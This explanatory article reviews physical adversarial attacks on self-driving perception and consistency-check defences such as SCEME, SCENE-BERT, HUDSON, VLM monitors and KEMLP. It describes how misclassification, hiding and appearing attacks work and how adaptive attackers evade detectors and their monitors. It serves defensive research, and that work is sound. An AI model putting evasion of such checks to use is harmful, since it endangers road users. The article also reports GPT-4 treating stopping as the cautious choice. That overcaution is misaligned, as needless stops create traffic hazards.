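# Semantic and Spatio-Temporal Consistency Checks Against Adversarial Attacks on Driving Perception

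## The attacks, the perception pipeline and what a consistency check compares

Cars with driver-assistance or self-driving functions use cameras and neural networks to detect and label road signs, vehicles and pedestrians. People can mislead those networks from the roadside with physical adversarial examples, which are stickers, projections, displays or objects designed to make a perception model give a wrong output. Researchers have tested these on traffic signs since 2017. One defence is a consistency check, which leaves the network unchanged. It compares the network's output with other evidence about the same object or scene and raises an alarm when the two disagree. For example, if the network reports a stop sign in the middle lane of a motorway, a check can flag the report however high the network's confidence score.

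### One stop sign, from camera to brakes

A car approaches a junction at 30 mph, with a camera that delivers perhaps 20 frames a second. In each frame, a neural network called the detector draws a bounding box (a rectangle with a centre, a height and a width) around every object it finds and attaches a label such as "stop sign". A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a track, the history of one object, and keeps the track alive for a short time if the detector misses a few frames. The planner uses the tracks to decide what the car should do, such as stop at the line when there is a stop sign ahead, and a controller turns the plan into braking. Engineers call the car carrying this system the ego vehicle. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of driving AI, describes this chain of separate modules as the usual design in industry. At the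 time, single networks that go straight from camera to steering were for demonstration only.

A false reading enters at the detector because the attacker controls only what the camera captures. The tracker and planner have no independent data about the sign, and other sensors rarely help. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that sign recognition uses only camera images, so lidar (ranging by laser) cannot make up for a camera's mistake.

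A false reading often doesn't affect the car's braking. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed clean and attacked printed stop signs at distances from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often each detector found them. They then fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. Five pairings of a published attack with a detector hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, but none made the car cross the stop line in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks failed because the car only has to detect the sign in time to stop. At 30 mph it needs about 15 m, and one attack that worked well from far away still left the sign detectable in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m, so the tracker had the sign before the car had to brake.

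The frame averages also make the attacks look more effective than they are. The 71% comes from stickers tested on YOLO v2, an old detector that finds almost no signs beyond 20 m. Averaged in the same way, its miss rate for the untouched sign is about 66%. But when Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around braking distance, the violation rate rose by around 70%, so the pipeline protects the car much less against attackers who take it into account.

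Shen and colleagues reached a similar result in a simulator, where they tested three hiding attacks at five speeds, under three lighting conditions and three weather conditions. Two of the attacks never caused a violation, and the third did so only at 10 mph. The researchers attribute this mainly to the tracker, which maintained the sign's track from earlier frames. Tracking can also help an attacker. *SoK*, a later survey of 121 papers by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), treats tracking as a stage that can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one. If the detector reports a false sign in most frames, the sign may be present in all of them after tracking.

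### Three kinds of attack

A misclassification attack changes the label a perception system gives an object. In the best-known example, which is also one of the earliest, Eykholt and colleagues in 2017 put black and white stickers on a stop sign in a pattern meant to pass for graffiti, and a classifier labelled the sign as Speed Limit 45. They called the method robust physical perturbations (RP2) because it accounted for changes in distance, angle and light. Pavlitska and colleagues describe the classifier as a small network, with three convolutional layers and one more on top, that labelled images of signs but did not have to find the sign in a street. Another group soon objected that altered stop signs did not fool standard detectors, but later fooled one by making large, obvious changes to the sign. By 2018 the RP2 team had extended its method to detectors.

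A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object. In an *AdROD* (2026) experiment on a private road, a camera on a vehicle approached a stop sign with a printed patch on it, starting from 20 m away. An undefended YOLO detector stopped detecting the sign only once the camera was close enough for the patch to work.

An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there. Shen and colleagues note that attackers have used projectors and digital billboards to display misleading images. Someone could, for example, project a stop sign onto a wall beside the road or flash one on a billboard. The image does not have to look like a sign to a person. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues printed posters that resemble logos or street art, and detectors reported them as stop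 signs and 5 km/h speed limits.

The harm differs too. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic, while a car that detects a false one may brake hard with a lorry behind it. If the car mistakes one sign for another, the harm depends on which two signs are involved.

### Why the attack can be in plain sight

Much research on defences assumes a change too small for anyone to notice. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the usual definition: the altered image x̃ must lie within a fixed small distance ε of the original x, written ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε. Two leading defences rest on it. Adversarial training searches for the worst image inside that boundary and trains the network to label it correctly. Randomised smoothing adds random noise of spread σ to the image many times over and takes the commonest answer. If that answer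 has a probability of at least p_A, and every other answer has at most p_B, then no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Stickers change an image far more than the guarantee covers. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two printed bars covered about 19% of a real Speed Limit 35 sign. Four undefended classifiers, each shown the sign at four distances, got it right in 6 of 16 cases. If the sign fills 32 by 32 pixels and the bars shift every colour value beneath them by half its range, they change about 195 pixels with three colour values each. The distance between the clean and altered images is then √(585 × 0.25), or roughly 12. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 and a nearly unanimous answer (p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01) gives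 R of about 1.2, a tenth of that distance. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that certified defences dealt only with small digital changes and that extending them to physical attacks was an open problem.

The attacker has no reason to keep the perturbation within the bound ε, as long as nobody removes the sticker and the driver doesn't overrule the car in time. The attack by Ma and colleagues worked even though people could notice it. When they showed images to 121 people, 21% took the attack image for a real sign, and 41% thought it likely to appear in daily life.

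Some attacks use light to escape the human eye. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an overview, describes GhostStripe, which its creators report is invisible to people. It also covers attacks that use shadows or, at night, retroreflective patches. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) simulates an infrared display that makes classifiers misread stop signs and German 30 km/h signs. The camera can still record a large change in such cases.

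A consistency check doesn't need to assume a limit on how many pixels the attacker altered, because it tests the perception pipeline's output.

### What a check can compare

Shen and colleagues define consistency checking as checking suspect information against other measurements, ideally independent ones, or against properties of the thing itself that should not vary. Six of the nine defence methods in their survey work this way.

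A consistency check can compare a detected object with the scene around it. Stop signs stand on posts at junctions, near road markings and kerbs, and rarely appear in the sky or on the side of a bus. A check can also compare the object's attributes with what is expected, since a stop sign should be a red octagon with the word STOP on it. Another option is to run a second model on the same image. This helps only to the extent that the two models fail on different images, and attacks often transfer between models. Ma and colleagues optimized a stop-sign poster for one detector and found that six others also reported a stop sign, in 64% to 100% of frames on average.

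A consistency check can compare the current frame with earlier ones. A sign seen at 20 m should still be visible at 18 m, slightly larger, and some designers rely on physical attacks flickering from frame to frame. Checking motion is a stricter test. The ego vehicle's speed and direction determine how a sign fixed to the ground moves through the image, while a picture of a sign on the back of the van ahead moves with the van.

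The evidence a check can use depends on the attack. A misclassified or invented sign comes with a bounding box, so a check can examine what is inside the box and around it. A hiding attack leaves no box, so the check needs another reason to expect an object, such as a track that ended too early or a second model that still finds the sign.

### Measuring a check, and the attacker who knows about it

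Most checks score how inconsistent a report looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of benign cases that do. If a check raises an alarm on 90 of 100 attacked signs and on 20 of 1,000 ordinary ones, the rates are 90% and 2%.

Both rates depend on the threshold. Suppose three attacked signs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three attacks and raises one false alarm. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three attacks, still with one false alarm, and a threshold of 0.65 catches two with no false alarms. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds, and ROC-AUC is the area under it. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher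 than a randomly chosen benign case, so it is 1 for a perfect check and 0.5 for random guessing. In this example, the attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.89.

ROC-AUC is useful for comparing checks, but it includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use on a road. At 20 frames a second, a false positive rate of 1% per frame means a false alarm about every five seconds. False alarms carry their own dangers, and a check with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 can still raise them this often.

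All these figures also depend on whether the attacker is adaptive, meaning that they know about the check and try to fool both it and the detector. Suppose an ordinary attack fools the detector in 80 of 100 attempts and the check flags 72 of those 80, so 8 get through. An adaptive attacker may have to use a weaker pattern that fools the detector in only 50 of 100 attempts, but if the check flags 20 of those 50, 30 get through. The check's true positive rate has then dropped from 90% to 40%, and nearly four times as many attacks affect the car's braking.

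Testing against old attacks cannot reveal this. Of the eight defence papers that Shen and colleagues reviewed, only three tested any form of adaptive attack, and one of those only ran existing attacks against its own defence model. A high detection rate measured without an adaptive test is best read as an upper limit.

### How real the threat is on production cars

Most papers on these attacks report success against research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They reproduced three published hiding attacks, including RP2, and built each against two research detectors, with no knowledge of the cars' own software. They then borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading US brands and drove each at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign.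 Counting only the signs each car supports, they tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, with three runs of each.

Two of the 30 worked in all three runs, both on the stop-sign function of the same car. The other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

The team suggests that memory is a large part of the explanation. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove the car past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. An ordinary tracker drops a lost object within about three seconds, but these systems stored the sign's type and location until the car had passed that spot.

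For a hiding attack this is bad news. If the system recognises the sign even once on the approach, it keeps it, so the attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could commit the sign to memory. An appearing attack needs only one such moment. Wang and colleagues turn this into a formula. Divide the approach into m windows, each just long enough for the system to store a sign, and let f₁ to f_m be the attack's success rates in those windows. Then

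hiding success = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m)

The number of windows is m = d/(vt), where d is the distance from which the detector can find the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time needed to store the sign. If an attack has a 50% success rate in each window, hiding works 25% of the time and appearing 75% with two windows. With five windows, the figures are 3% and 97%. The team applied this calculation to RP2's measured results on a research detector, with an attacker who knew everything about that detector, and the success rate fell from an average of 57% across frames to 6.6%.

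Multiplying the rates assumes that the windows are independent, but they probably aren't. A patch that works at 15 m is more likely than average to work at 12 m, and such a correlation raises the hiding figure and lowers the appearing one. The formula also casts some doubt on the road test, because a car has six times as many windows at 5 mph as at 30 mph, which makes a hiding attack much less likely to succeed. Memory is unlikely to explain all the results, since the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car that the attacks fooled has it.

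Wang and colleagues did not test a misclassification attack, which falls in between. If the system keeps its first reading of a sign, the attack must work at long range. If later readings replace earlier ones, the attack must make the system misread the speed limit in the last window before the car passes the sign.

They also didn't test appearing attacks on the cars. Ma and colleagues, who include two members of that team, later tested such attacks on two production cars from leading brands. They drove past their posters ten times for each arrangement, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory. In 97% of passes, the car's display showed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign that did not exist. In a separate simulation, a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Earlier attacks of the same kind never made it stop, because the detector picked them up only at short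 range.

This preprint reports its authors' tests of their own attack, on two cars during one sunny afternoon. A false sign appearing on the dashboard also doesn't show that the car would make an emergency stop. Still, the result agrees with the memory formula's prediction. On present evidence, published sticker attacks mostly fail to hide signs from production cars, but making a car report a sign that isn't there looks practical.

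Because the car stores a sign once it has detected it, a consistency check has to recover a hidden sign in only one window, but it has to reject a false sign in every window, starting with the first, before the system stores it.

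## Checking a label against the rest of the scene

A check that compares an object with its surroundings needs only one image, so it can run the first time a sign appears, before the car stores it. A driver who saw a motorway speed limit beside a stop line, a zebra crossing and a street nameplate would suspect a mistake. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built a check of this kind for object detectors, called SCEME (Structure ContExt ModEl), which they believe was the first.

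### How SCEME describes a region

SCEME extends Faster R-CNN, a two-stage object detector. The first stage proposes rectangular regions that might hold an object, often several for the same object. The second stage gives each region a label or calls it background. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about Faster R-CNN and alters one object or one patch of background to make the second stage fail.

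SCEME treats the image as a graph. Every region is a node, one more node stands for the whole scene, and every node connects to every other. A region's node starts with a list of numbers r, the features from which Faster R-CNN chooses the label. SCEME then adjusts r in the light of four relations:

- Same object: regions that cover one object should get the same label.
- Object and object: some things occur together, at typical distances and relative sizes.
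- Object and background: a stop sign tends to have road or pavement near it.
- Object and scene: the image as a whole makes some objects likelier than others.

Nobody labels these relations by hand. An attention mechanism compares a region's location, appearance and scale with those of every other region and gives each of the others a weight. The weighted sum of their features is a message, v. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network with a memory, then merges v into r. In its standard form, the unit computes

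reset gate: γr = σ(Wr v + Ur r)

update gate: γu = σ(Wu v + Uu r)

candidate: h = tanh(W v + U(γr ⊙ r))

new features: r′ = γu ⊙ r + (1 − γu) ⊙ h

Here σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the matrices W and U are learned during training. The reset gate controls how much of r goes into the candidate, and the update gate controls how much of r is kept. If one entry of r is 0.8, the candidate is 0.2 and the update gate is 0.75, the new entry is 0.65. An update gate close to 1 means that the surroundings changed r little.

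One GRU handles the message from the other regions, a second handles the features of the scene node, and SCEME averages their outputs. Li and colleagues freeze Faster R-CNN's weights and train the rest to detect objects from the adjusted features. During training they randomly blank out part of r, which forces SCEME to rely more on the neighbours.

For the check itself, they keep the original features and the gates, because the gates record how the surroundings acted on the region. With two gates from each GRU, the region's context profile is

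x = [r, γu1, γu2, γr1, γr2]

### Comparing the profile with the label

Context profiles of the same class should resemble one another, so Li and colleagues train a separate auto-encoder for each class. An auto-encoder is a network that compresses its input into a much shorter code and then rebuilds the input from that code. If all its training profiles come from cars, the code suits cars, and the network rebuilds the profile of a giraffe badly. For a region with predicted class c, SCEME computes

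error = L(x, A_c(x))

where A_c is the auto-encoder for class c and L measures the difference between the profile and its reconstruction. If the error passes a threshold, SCEME raises an alarm for that region.

Suppose stickers make Faster R-CNN label a stop sign at a junction as a speed limit. The first stage still proposes several regions around the sign, and SCEME builds a profile for each. The features r may already resemble those of a speed limit sign, since the detector chose the false label from them. But the gates also depend on the stop line, the crossing and the nameplate. SCEME passes each profile to the speed-limit auto-encoder, which was trained mostly on profiles of signs in other settings and so reconstructs these poorly. SCEME detects the attack if the reconstruction error for at least one region exceeds the threshold.

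When an attack hides an object, the first stage usually still proposes a region for it, but the second stage labels that region as background. SCEME therefore has an auto-encoder for background too, which it uses to check these regions. In fewer than 1% of hiding attacks, the first stage proposed no region for the object, so there was nothing to check.

### Results on everyday photographs

Li and colleagues tested SCEME on two standard image datasets, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes and averages 2.3 objects per image, while MS COCO has 80 classes and averages 7.7. Their digital attacks changed pixels inside an object's bounding box. Their "physical" attacks used sticker patterns that the team added to the images with software instead of printing them.

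For comparison, they ran feature squeezing, a 2018 defence that reduces the number of colours in an image, smooths it and checks whether the network's output changes. They also tested a version of SCEME whose auto-encoders received only r, without the gates. The table gives the ROC-AUC for individual regions.

| Attack | VOC: SCEME | VOC: r only | VOC: feature squeezing | COCO: SCEME | COCO: r only | COCO: feature squeezing |
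|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital misclassification | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Digital hiding | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Digital appearing | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Sticker misclassification | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Sticker hiding | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Sticker appearing | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

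SCEME scores above 0.95 in nine of the twelve tests and beats feature squeezing in all of them. It keeps most of this gain without the gates, which add at most about 0.01 for hiding attacks and between 0.02 and 0.07 for misclassification. Li and colleagues point out that r contains some context, because each feature deep in Faster R-CNN depends on a large part of the image. Even so, much of what SCEME detects could just be regions whose features look odd for their labels.

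The team got much weaker results from a simpler context test, which looked for misclassified objects using a graph of how often classes occur together in the training images. The test scored 0.68 and 0.81 on VOC, and 0.61 and 0.55 on COCO.

SCEME also works on images with a single object, where it relies on the object's appearance, its overlapping regions and the background. For digital misclassification on COCO, the ROC-AUC was 0.98 with one object, 0.89 with four and 0.97 with six. On VOC the dip was shallower, from 0.93 to 0.89, followed by a rise to 0.91. The researchers attribute the dip to objects getting smaller as their number grows, which leaves each with fewer regions to compare, and the recovery to there being enough objects for their relations to help.

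For driving, the number of regions per object probably matters more. When Faster R-CNN proposed only one to three regions for the attacked object, the ROC-AUC for detecting digital misclassification attacks was 0.83 on VOC and 0.90 on COCO. With nine to twelve regions, it was 0.95 and 0.99. A distant sign fills few pixels and is likely to get few regions, so SCEME may be weakest while the car is still far from the sign, when rejecting a false sign is most useful.

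Invented objects were also harder to detect when they overlapped no real object. For digital appearing attacks, the detection score was 0.75 on VOC and 0.77 on COCO with no overlap, compared with 0.92 and 0.91 with the most overlap. Detection scores were higher for the sticker versions, at 0.94 and 0.98 with no overlap.

### Whether anyone tested the stop-sign example

*Connecting the Dots* opens with a stop sign that a network misreads as a speed limit, but neither of its datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO, could test this example. PASCAL VOC has no traffic signs, and COCO has stop signs and traffic lights but no speed limit signs. Because many COCO classes had too few examples, Li and colleagues trained auto-encoders for only twelve labels and evaluated misclassifications into them: car, dining table, chair, bowl, giraffe, person, zebra, elephant, cow, cat, stop sign and background.

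A separate test used 1,000 attacked stop signs from COCO, all of which Faster R-CNN got wrong. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, SCEME caught 54% of them, SCEME without its gates caught 33%, and feature squeezing caught none. The full version of SCEME caught 74% at a false positive rate of 1% and 93% at 10%.

None of the false labels was another road sign, though. A stop sign labelled as a giraffe or a dining table is out of place almost anywhere on a road. A speed limit sign has a different face from a stop sign and sometimes stands in a different place, but drivers often see one just past a junction. We can therefore learn little from the 54% about mistaking one road sign for another, which is the confusion that matters most, and I expect a lower figure for it.

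False alarms also add up, because these rates are per region. A street scene with 20 regions over ordinary objects, filmed at 20 frames a second, produces 400 regions a second. A false positive rate of 0.1% then gives a false alarm every two or three seconds on average, although the alarms would come in bursts because successive frames are so alike.

### Describing the scene in a sentence

SCEME takes its regions and features from inside Faster R-CNN, so it can't be attached to a single-stage detector such as YOLO, which produces boxes and labels in one pass. It also needs retraining whenever the detector changes. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), written by a team that included several SCEME researchers, removed the dependence on the detector's internals by using only its final output.

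The SCENE-BERT check divides the image into a three-by-three grid. Each detected object becomes a "word" made of its label and the cell that holds the centre of its bounding box. A street scene might become "traffic light in cell 2, bus in cell 5, car in cell 6". With COCO's 80 classes and nine cells, the vocabulary has 720 words.

The team then trained a BERT-type language model on sentences made from the datasets' correct labels. BERT models learn by predicting randomly hidden words from the rest of the sentence. To check a new image, SCENE-BERT hides each word in turn and records the model's confidence in the word that the detector reported. The lowest confidence is the image's score, and a low score raises the alarm. If the three words above get 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the image scores 0.3. If an attack turns the bus into a dining table and the model gives that word 0.01, the score falls to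 0.01 or less.

On VOC with Faster R-CNN, SCENE-BERT had a ROC-AUC of 0.88 for misclassification, 0.88 for appearing attacks and 0.74 for hiding. SCEME, scored on whole images for this comparison, had 0.93, 0.87 and 0.95 respectively. With YOLO, which SCEME can't protect, SCENE-BERT did about as well as with Faster R-CNN. On COCO, with either detector, SCENE-BERT scored between 0.84 and 0.88 for misclassification and appearing attacks, but only 0.55 for hiding.

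The hiding result follows from the check's design. A hidden object leaves no word to test, so the check can detect the attack only if the remaining words look strange without it. Removing one person from a crowd, for example, leaves an ordinary sentence. Feature squeezing, which ignores context, did better on COCO's hidden objects, at 0.74 with Faster R-CNN and 0.60 with YOLO.

### Empty roads and labels that fit

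Yin and colleagues left out images with a single object. This was necessary for SCENE-BERT, because when the only word is hidden, the model can predict only from how common each class is. A country road with one stop sign and no other traffic is such a case. SCEME can still use the sign's appearance and the background there, but it cannot use the relations between objects, which were the point of the method.

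Having more objects in a scene doesn't help expose a false label that fits the scene. SCENE-BERT missed a bus relabelled as a car, a keyboard relabelled as a laptop next to another laptop, and a person relabelled as a horse beside another person. Road signs are especially hard to check this way because 30 km/h and 80 km/h signs stand on the same kind of post beside the same kind of road, and traffic lights appear at the same junctions as stop signs.

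Yin and colleagues reply that an attack that fits the scene is likely to do less harm. For example, they say a stop sign read as a yield sign may not lead to an accident. This is doubtful as a general rule, because road authorities often choose a stop sign over a yield sign where drivers can't see the crossing traffic in time. Reading a 30 speed limit sign as 80 is also dangerous, even though the label fits the scene. Their argument is stronger when they say that context limits the attacker's choice of labels, and that other checks can examine the object itself.

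A consistency check can also flag a real scene because it is unusual. SCENE-BERT raised an alarm on an unaltered photograph of a boat and a cow, a pair that was rare or absent in its training data. On the road, the equivalent might be a worker holding up a stop sign in the middle of a motorway. A stop sign is unlikely there, but the car must obey it. More training data would reduce such false alarms, as the researchers suggest, but roadworks and accidents will keep producing scenes that are rare and important.

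### When the attacker knows about the check

The tests so far used attacks aimed only at the detector. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, tested SCEME against adaptive attacks, which also try to evade SCEME, again on VOC and COCO. They set its threshold so that it flagged 10% of benign images, a false-alarm rate far too high for driving. SCEME missed between 11% and 44% of the ordinary attacks that fooled the detector, depending on the dataset and the kind of attack, and between 76% and 96% of the adaptive ones.

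Adaptive attacks fooled the detector somewhat less often, but this loss was small compared with how much more often they evaded the check. For misclassification on COCO, the share of attempts that fooled the detector and evaded the check rose from 11% to 73%. On VOC, attackers without access to SCEME's parameters or training data evaded it about as often as those who knew everything, so keeping the model secret would not have helped much.

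These digital attacks could alter the whole image, whereas someone with a sticker can alter only the sign. When the team confined the changes to the target object, the success rate against the detector fell from 89% to 67% for misclassification attacks and from 68% to 35% for appearing attacks. The attacks that fooled the detector still usually passed the check. The team didn't test printed versions, so the success rate on a real road is unknown. Attacks also succeeded less often in images with more objects, which suggests that a crowded junction offers more protection than an empty road.

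The result is in line with later work on other defences. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against adversarial patches, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors, and found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass them. Defences with complex or randomised models and those that rely on properties common to all patches held up relatively well.

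### Language models as judges of the scene

Newer context checks tend to replace the purpose-built model with a large language model or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text. Such a model has been trained on descriptions of far more situations than COCO contains, and it can assess a scene without training examples of attacks. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced two test scenes that later studies reused. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car passes a billboard showing a stop sign, or follows a truck carrying a traffic light. The simulated car treated these as working signals and stopped in unsafe places, including in the middle of junctions and on a motorway.

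The detector is right about what the object looks like in both scenes, and only the surroundings show that the car should ignore it. GPT-4o, a VLM from OpenAI, missed most scenes like these, although the task ought to suit a VLM. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, gave it individual frames and asked whether they were normal. It flagged 30% of frames with traffic lights on a truck and 12% of those with a stop sign on a billboard, compared with 62% of frames with an obviously strange object, such as an elephant or a robot on the road. Its false positive rate was 3% over the whole dataset.

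The researchers suspect that their prompt contained too few examples and that simulated images are too unlike the model's training images. They used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models may well do better. But the model's general ability to describe images did not guarantee that it would flag a sign in the wrong place.

Ronecker and colleagues also built a check that needs no written answer. It cuts out each object, converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding, and compares that with the embeddings of objects from normal drives. An object far from all of them counts as an anomaly. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had already used embeddings this way for a fast first warning. In the 2025 test, the object-by-object version caught 54% of the truck frames, with a false positive rate of 17%. It caught 17% of the billboard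 frames, with a false positive rate of 11%, little better than chance. Comparing objects one at a time tends to find unfamiliar objects, and both stop signs and billboards are familiar.

HUDSON, the system presented in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2024), gives the language model text instead of images. It turns the output of the car's perception software into a written description of the location, the weather, the lanes and every tracked object, then asks the model whether the scene is consistent and what the car should do. HUDSON uses text because a pattern in the image could fool a VLM along with the detector. An attacker who controls only the labels and positions in a fixed description has fewer ways to mislead the language model.

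In CARLA, GPT-4 detected 83% of 3,300 simulated attacks, including every case in which a stop sign's label changed to a speed limit, an example SCEME never tested. But the result depends heavily on the set-up. Each case had four correct frames followed by three false ones, so the change of label was visible in the input. In the misclassification cases, the reason in GPT-4's output was a change over time 449 times and a clash with the setting 251 times. A sticker that works from the first frame produces no such change, and Song and colleagues found that HUDSON made fewer safe decisions as they removed correct frames.

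GPT-4 flagged something wrong in 90% of the cases with false stop signs but avoided an unnecessary stop in only 13%, because it treated stopping as the cautious choice. Without the prompt's instructions to look for inconsistencies, it classified none of the attacked scenes as inconsistent.

HUDSON also had trouble with empty roads. GPT-4 flagged seven of 100 benign scenes, five of them because there was nothing around the car, which it classed as unrealistic. It took 11.8 seconds on average to reply, during which a car at 30 mph travels almost 160 m. The fastest model in the study, Gemma, took 2.4 seconds, or about 32 m, but detected fewer attacks. Current models may be faster, but a check has at most about a second to reject a false sign before the car stores it.

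It is still unclear whether an attack that fools the detector would also fool a VLM that reads the image directly. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, fine-tuned VLMs for traffic signs, lane centring and vehicle detection. Under attacks absent from their training, the VLMs' accuracy fell by less than 8% on average, while conventional networks lost between 33% and 74%. They suggest running such a model in parallel with the existing perception system. A pattern designed to fool the VLM itself would be a harder test, and some researchers are already working on ways to protect VLMs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, detect altered images from a VLM's responses to a large set of general prompts. The method kept much of its performance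 on attacks that were not in its training data.

Two papers from 2026 ask the VLM a narrower question than whether a scene looks normal. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes a VLM that checks a short sequence of frames against stated expectations, for example that the traffic lights' states make sense for the junction and that nothing unexpected is in the drivable area. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues ask the VLM what the car should do, without showing it what the car did, and then compare the answer with the car's actual movement, so a stop sign on a billboard raises no alarm if the car drives past it.

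On 235 generated video clips, this two-step method caught 77% of the cases in which the car behaved wrongly, compared with 54% for a VLM that judged the video in one step. It also wrongly flagged 12% of the normal clips, compared with 7% for the one-step VLM. The clips showed unusual scenes but contained no adversarial attacks, so the test did not measure how well the monitor works under attack.

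## Checking a sign against rules for its shape, colour and text

If a car misreads a 30 km/h sign as 80, both labels fit the road equally well, so a check has to examine the sign itself. Road signs suit this better than most objects because governments publish exact designs for them. If the classifier labels an object a stop sign but the object is round instead of octagonal, something is wrong. Pedestrians and cyclists have no standard outline, so these checks deal almost entirely with signs.

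### Necessary and sufficient attributes

An attribute is necessary if every stop sign has it, and sufficient if only stop signs have it. The octagonal shape is necessary, so a sign without it is not a stop sign. The word STOP is roughly sufficient, because a road sign with that word is probably a stop sign.

Rules about necessary and sufficient attributes help against different attacks. A necessary attribute can expose a false stop sign, since a poster that fools the detector may not have eight sides. The same rule doesn't help when stickers make the classifier read a real stop sign as a speed limit sign, because the real sign has eight sides. A rule that speed limit signs are round would expose this error but wouldn't identify the sign. Identifying it requires a sufficient attribute, such as the word STOP.

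An attribute can be both. In most countries only the stop sign is octagonal, which lets drivers recognise it from behind or under snow.

Both rules have exceptions. A branch can hide two corners of the octagon, and some rectangular American signs read "STOP HERE ON RED". A check therefore has to weigh the rules against the classifier and against one another. It also can't replace a context check, because a photograph of a stop sign on a billboard has the same shape, colour and text as a real one.

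### How KEMLP weighs the rules

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, built a system, KEMLP, that does this weighing. In its simplest form it decides whether a cropped image shows a stop sign. It combines three kinds of model, each of which answers 1 for yes or 0 for no:

- The main classifier gives s*, its own answer to whether this is a stop sign.
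- Models for sufficient attributes give answers sᵢ, such as whether the image contains the word STOP. Gürel and colleagues call these models permissive.
- Models for necessary attributes give answers sⱼ, such as whether the image contains an octagon. They call these preventative.

The attribute models can be weak, and they need not be neural networks. An old-fashioned edge detector will do. KEMLP connects every answer to the final output o in a factor graph, a network in which each link is a rule with a weight. The probability of an output depends on the total weight of the rules it satisfies:

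P(o) ∝ exp( b + w* · 1(o = s*) + Σ wᵢ · 1(sᵢ ⇒ o) + Σ wⱼ · 1(o ⇒ sⱼ) )

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and b is a bias that depends on o. Comparing "stop sign" with "not a stop sign" gives a simple sum:

log-odds of a stop sign = b + w*(2s* − 1) + Σ wᵢsᵢ − Σ wⱼ(1 − sⱼ)

where b now stands for the difference between the two biases. The classifier pushes the sum up or down by w*. A sufficient attribute raises it when present and has no effect when absent. A necessary attribute lowers it when absent and has no effect when present.

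Suppose stickers make the classifier read a round speed limit sign as a stop sign. Let the classifier have a weight of 2, let the rules "a stop sign is octagonal" and "a stop sign has the word STOP" have weights of 1.5 each, and let b be 0. The attribute models find neither an octagon nor the word STOP, so the log-odds are 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1, and the probability of a stop sign is 1/(1 + e), or 27%. With only one attribute model, the log-odds would be +0.5 and the probability 62%, so the sign would still be misread as a stop sign.

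When stickers make the classifier miss a real stop sign, the classifier contributes −2 to the log-odds. The two necessary rules contribute nothing because the sign breaks neither, so the probability stays at 12%. If KEMLP also has the sufficient rules "an octagon means a stop sign" and "STOP means a stop sign", at 1.5 each, the log-odds become −2 + 3 = +1 and the probability rises to 73%.

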